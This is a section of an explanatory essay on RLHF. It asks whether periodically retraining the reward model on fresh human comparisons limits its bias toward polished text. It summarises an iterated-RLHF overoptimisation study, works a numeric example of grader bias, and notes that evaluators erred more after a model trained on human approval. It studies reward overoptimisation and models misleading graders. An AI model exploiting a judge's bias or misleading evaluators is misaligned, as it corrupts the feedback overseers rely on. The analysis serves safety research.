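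### Can regular relabelling keep the bias in check?

One reply to these worries is that developers can update the judge during training. They can pause from time to time, have people compare the model's latest answers, retrain the judge on those comparisons, and then resume training the model. This deals with distribution shift directly, because the judge learns from the kind of text it is about to score.

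*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this process with small models, using a larger reward model in place of the human graders. The gap between the judge's scores and the simulated graders' scores tended to shrink each round, though most versions of the method gained little after the third, and a small gap remained after the fourth. Retraining the judge on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the model from its original version each round was also safer, because a model that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

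These results support relabelling as a way to correct errors that the judge makes and the graders don't. They can't show what happens when the graders are biased, because the simulation treats the graders' scores as the truth. In the selection example, if graders gave polish a bonus of 0.1, perfect relabelling would lower the judge's bonus only from 0.3 to 0.1. With the wider spread of polish, 26% of the gain from selection would still come from polish, and that share would grow if the texts varied even more in polish. If the graders' bonus were above 0.3, relabelling would make the judge worse.

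Real graders also make errors that don't cancel out. In the two data sets analysed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, inconsistent ratings leaned one way. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful. Those ratings were about harm, not polish, but they show that more labels aren't necessarily better ones. The labels may even get worse from round to round, since human evaluators in an earlier experiment made more errors after a model had trained on human approval.

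Relabelling is therefore more likely to work if each round also includes conflict pairs made from damaged copies of the model's latest answers, because the labels for these pairs don't depend on a grader's impression. Each round needs ordinary pairs too, to guard against over-correction.
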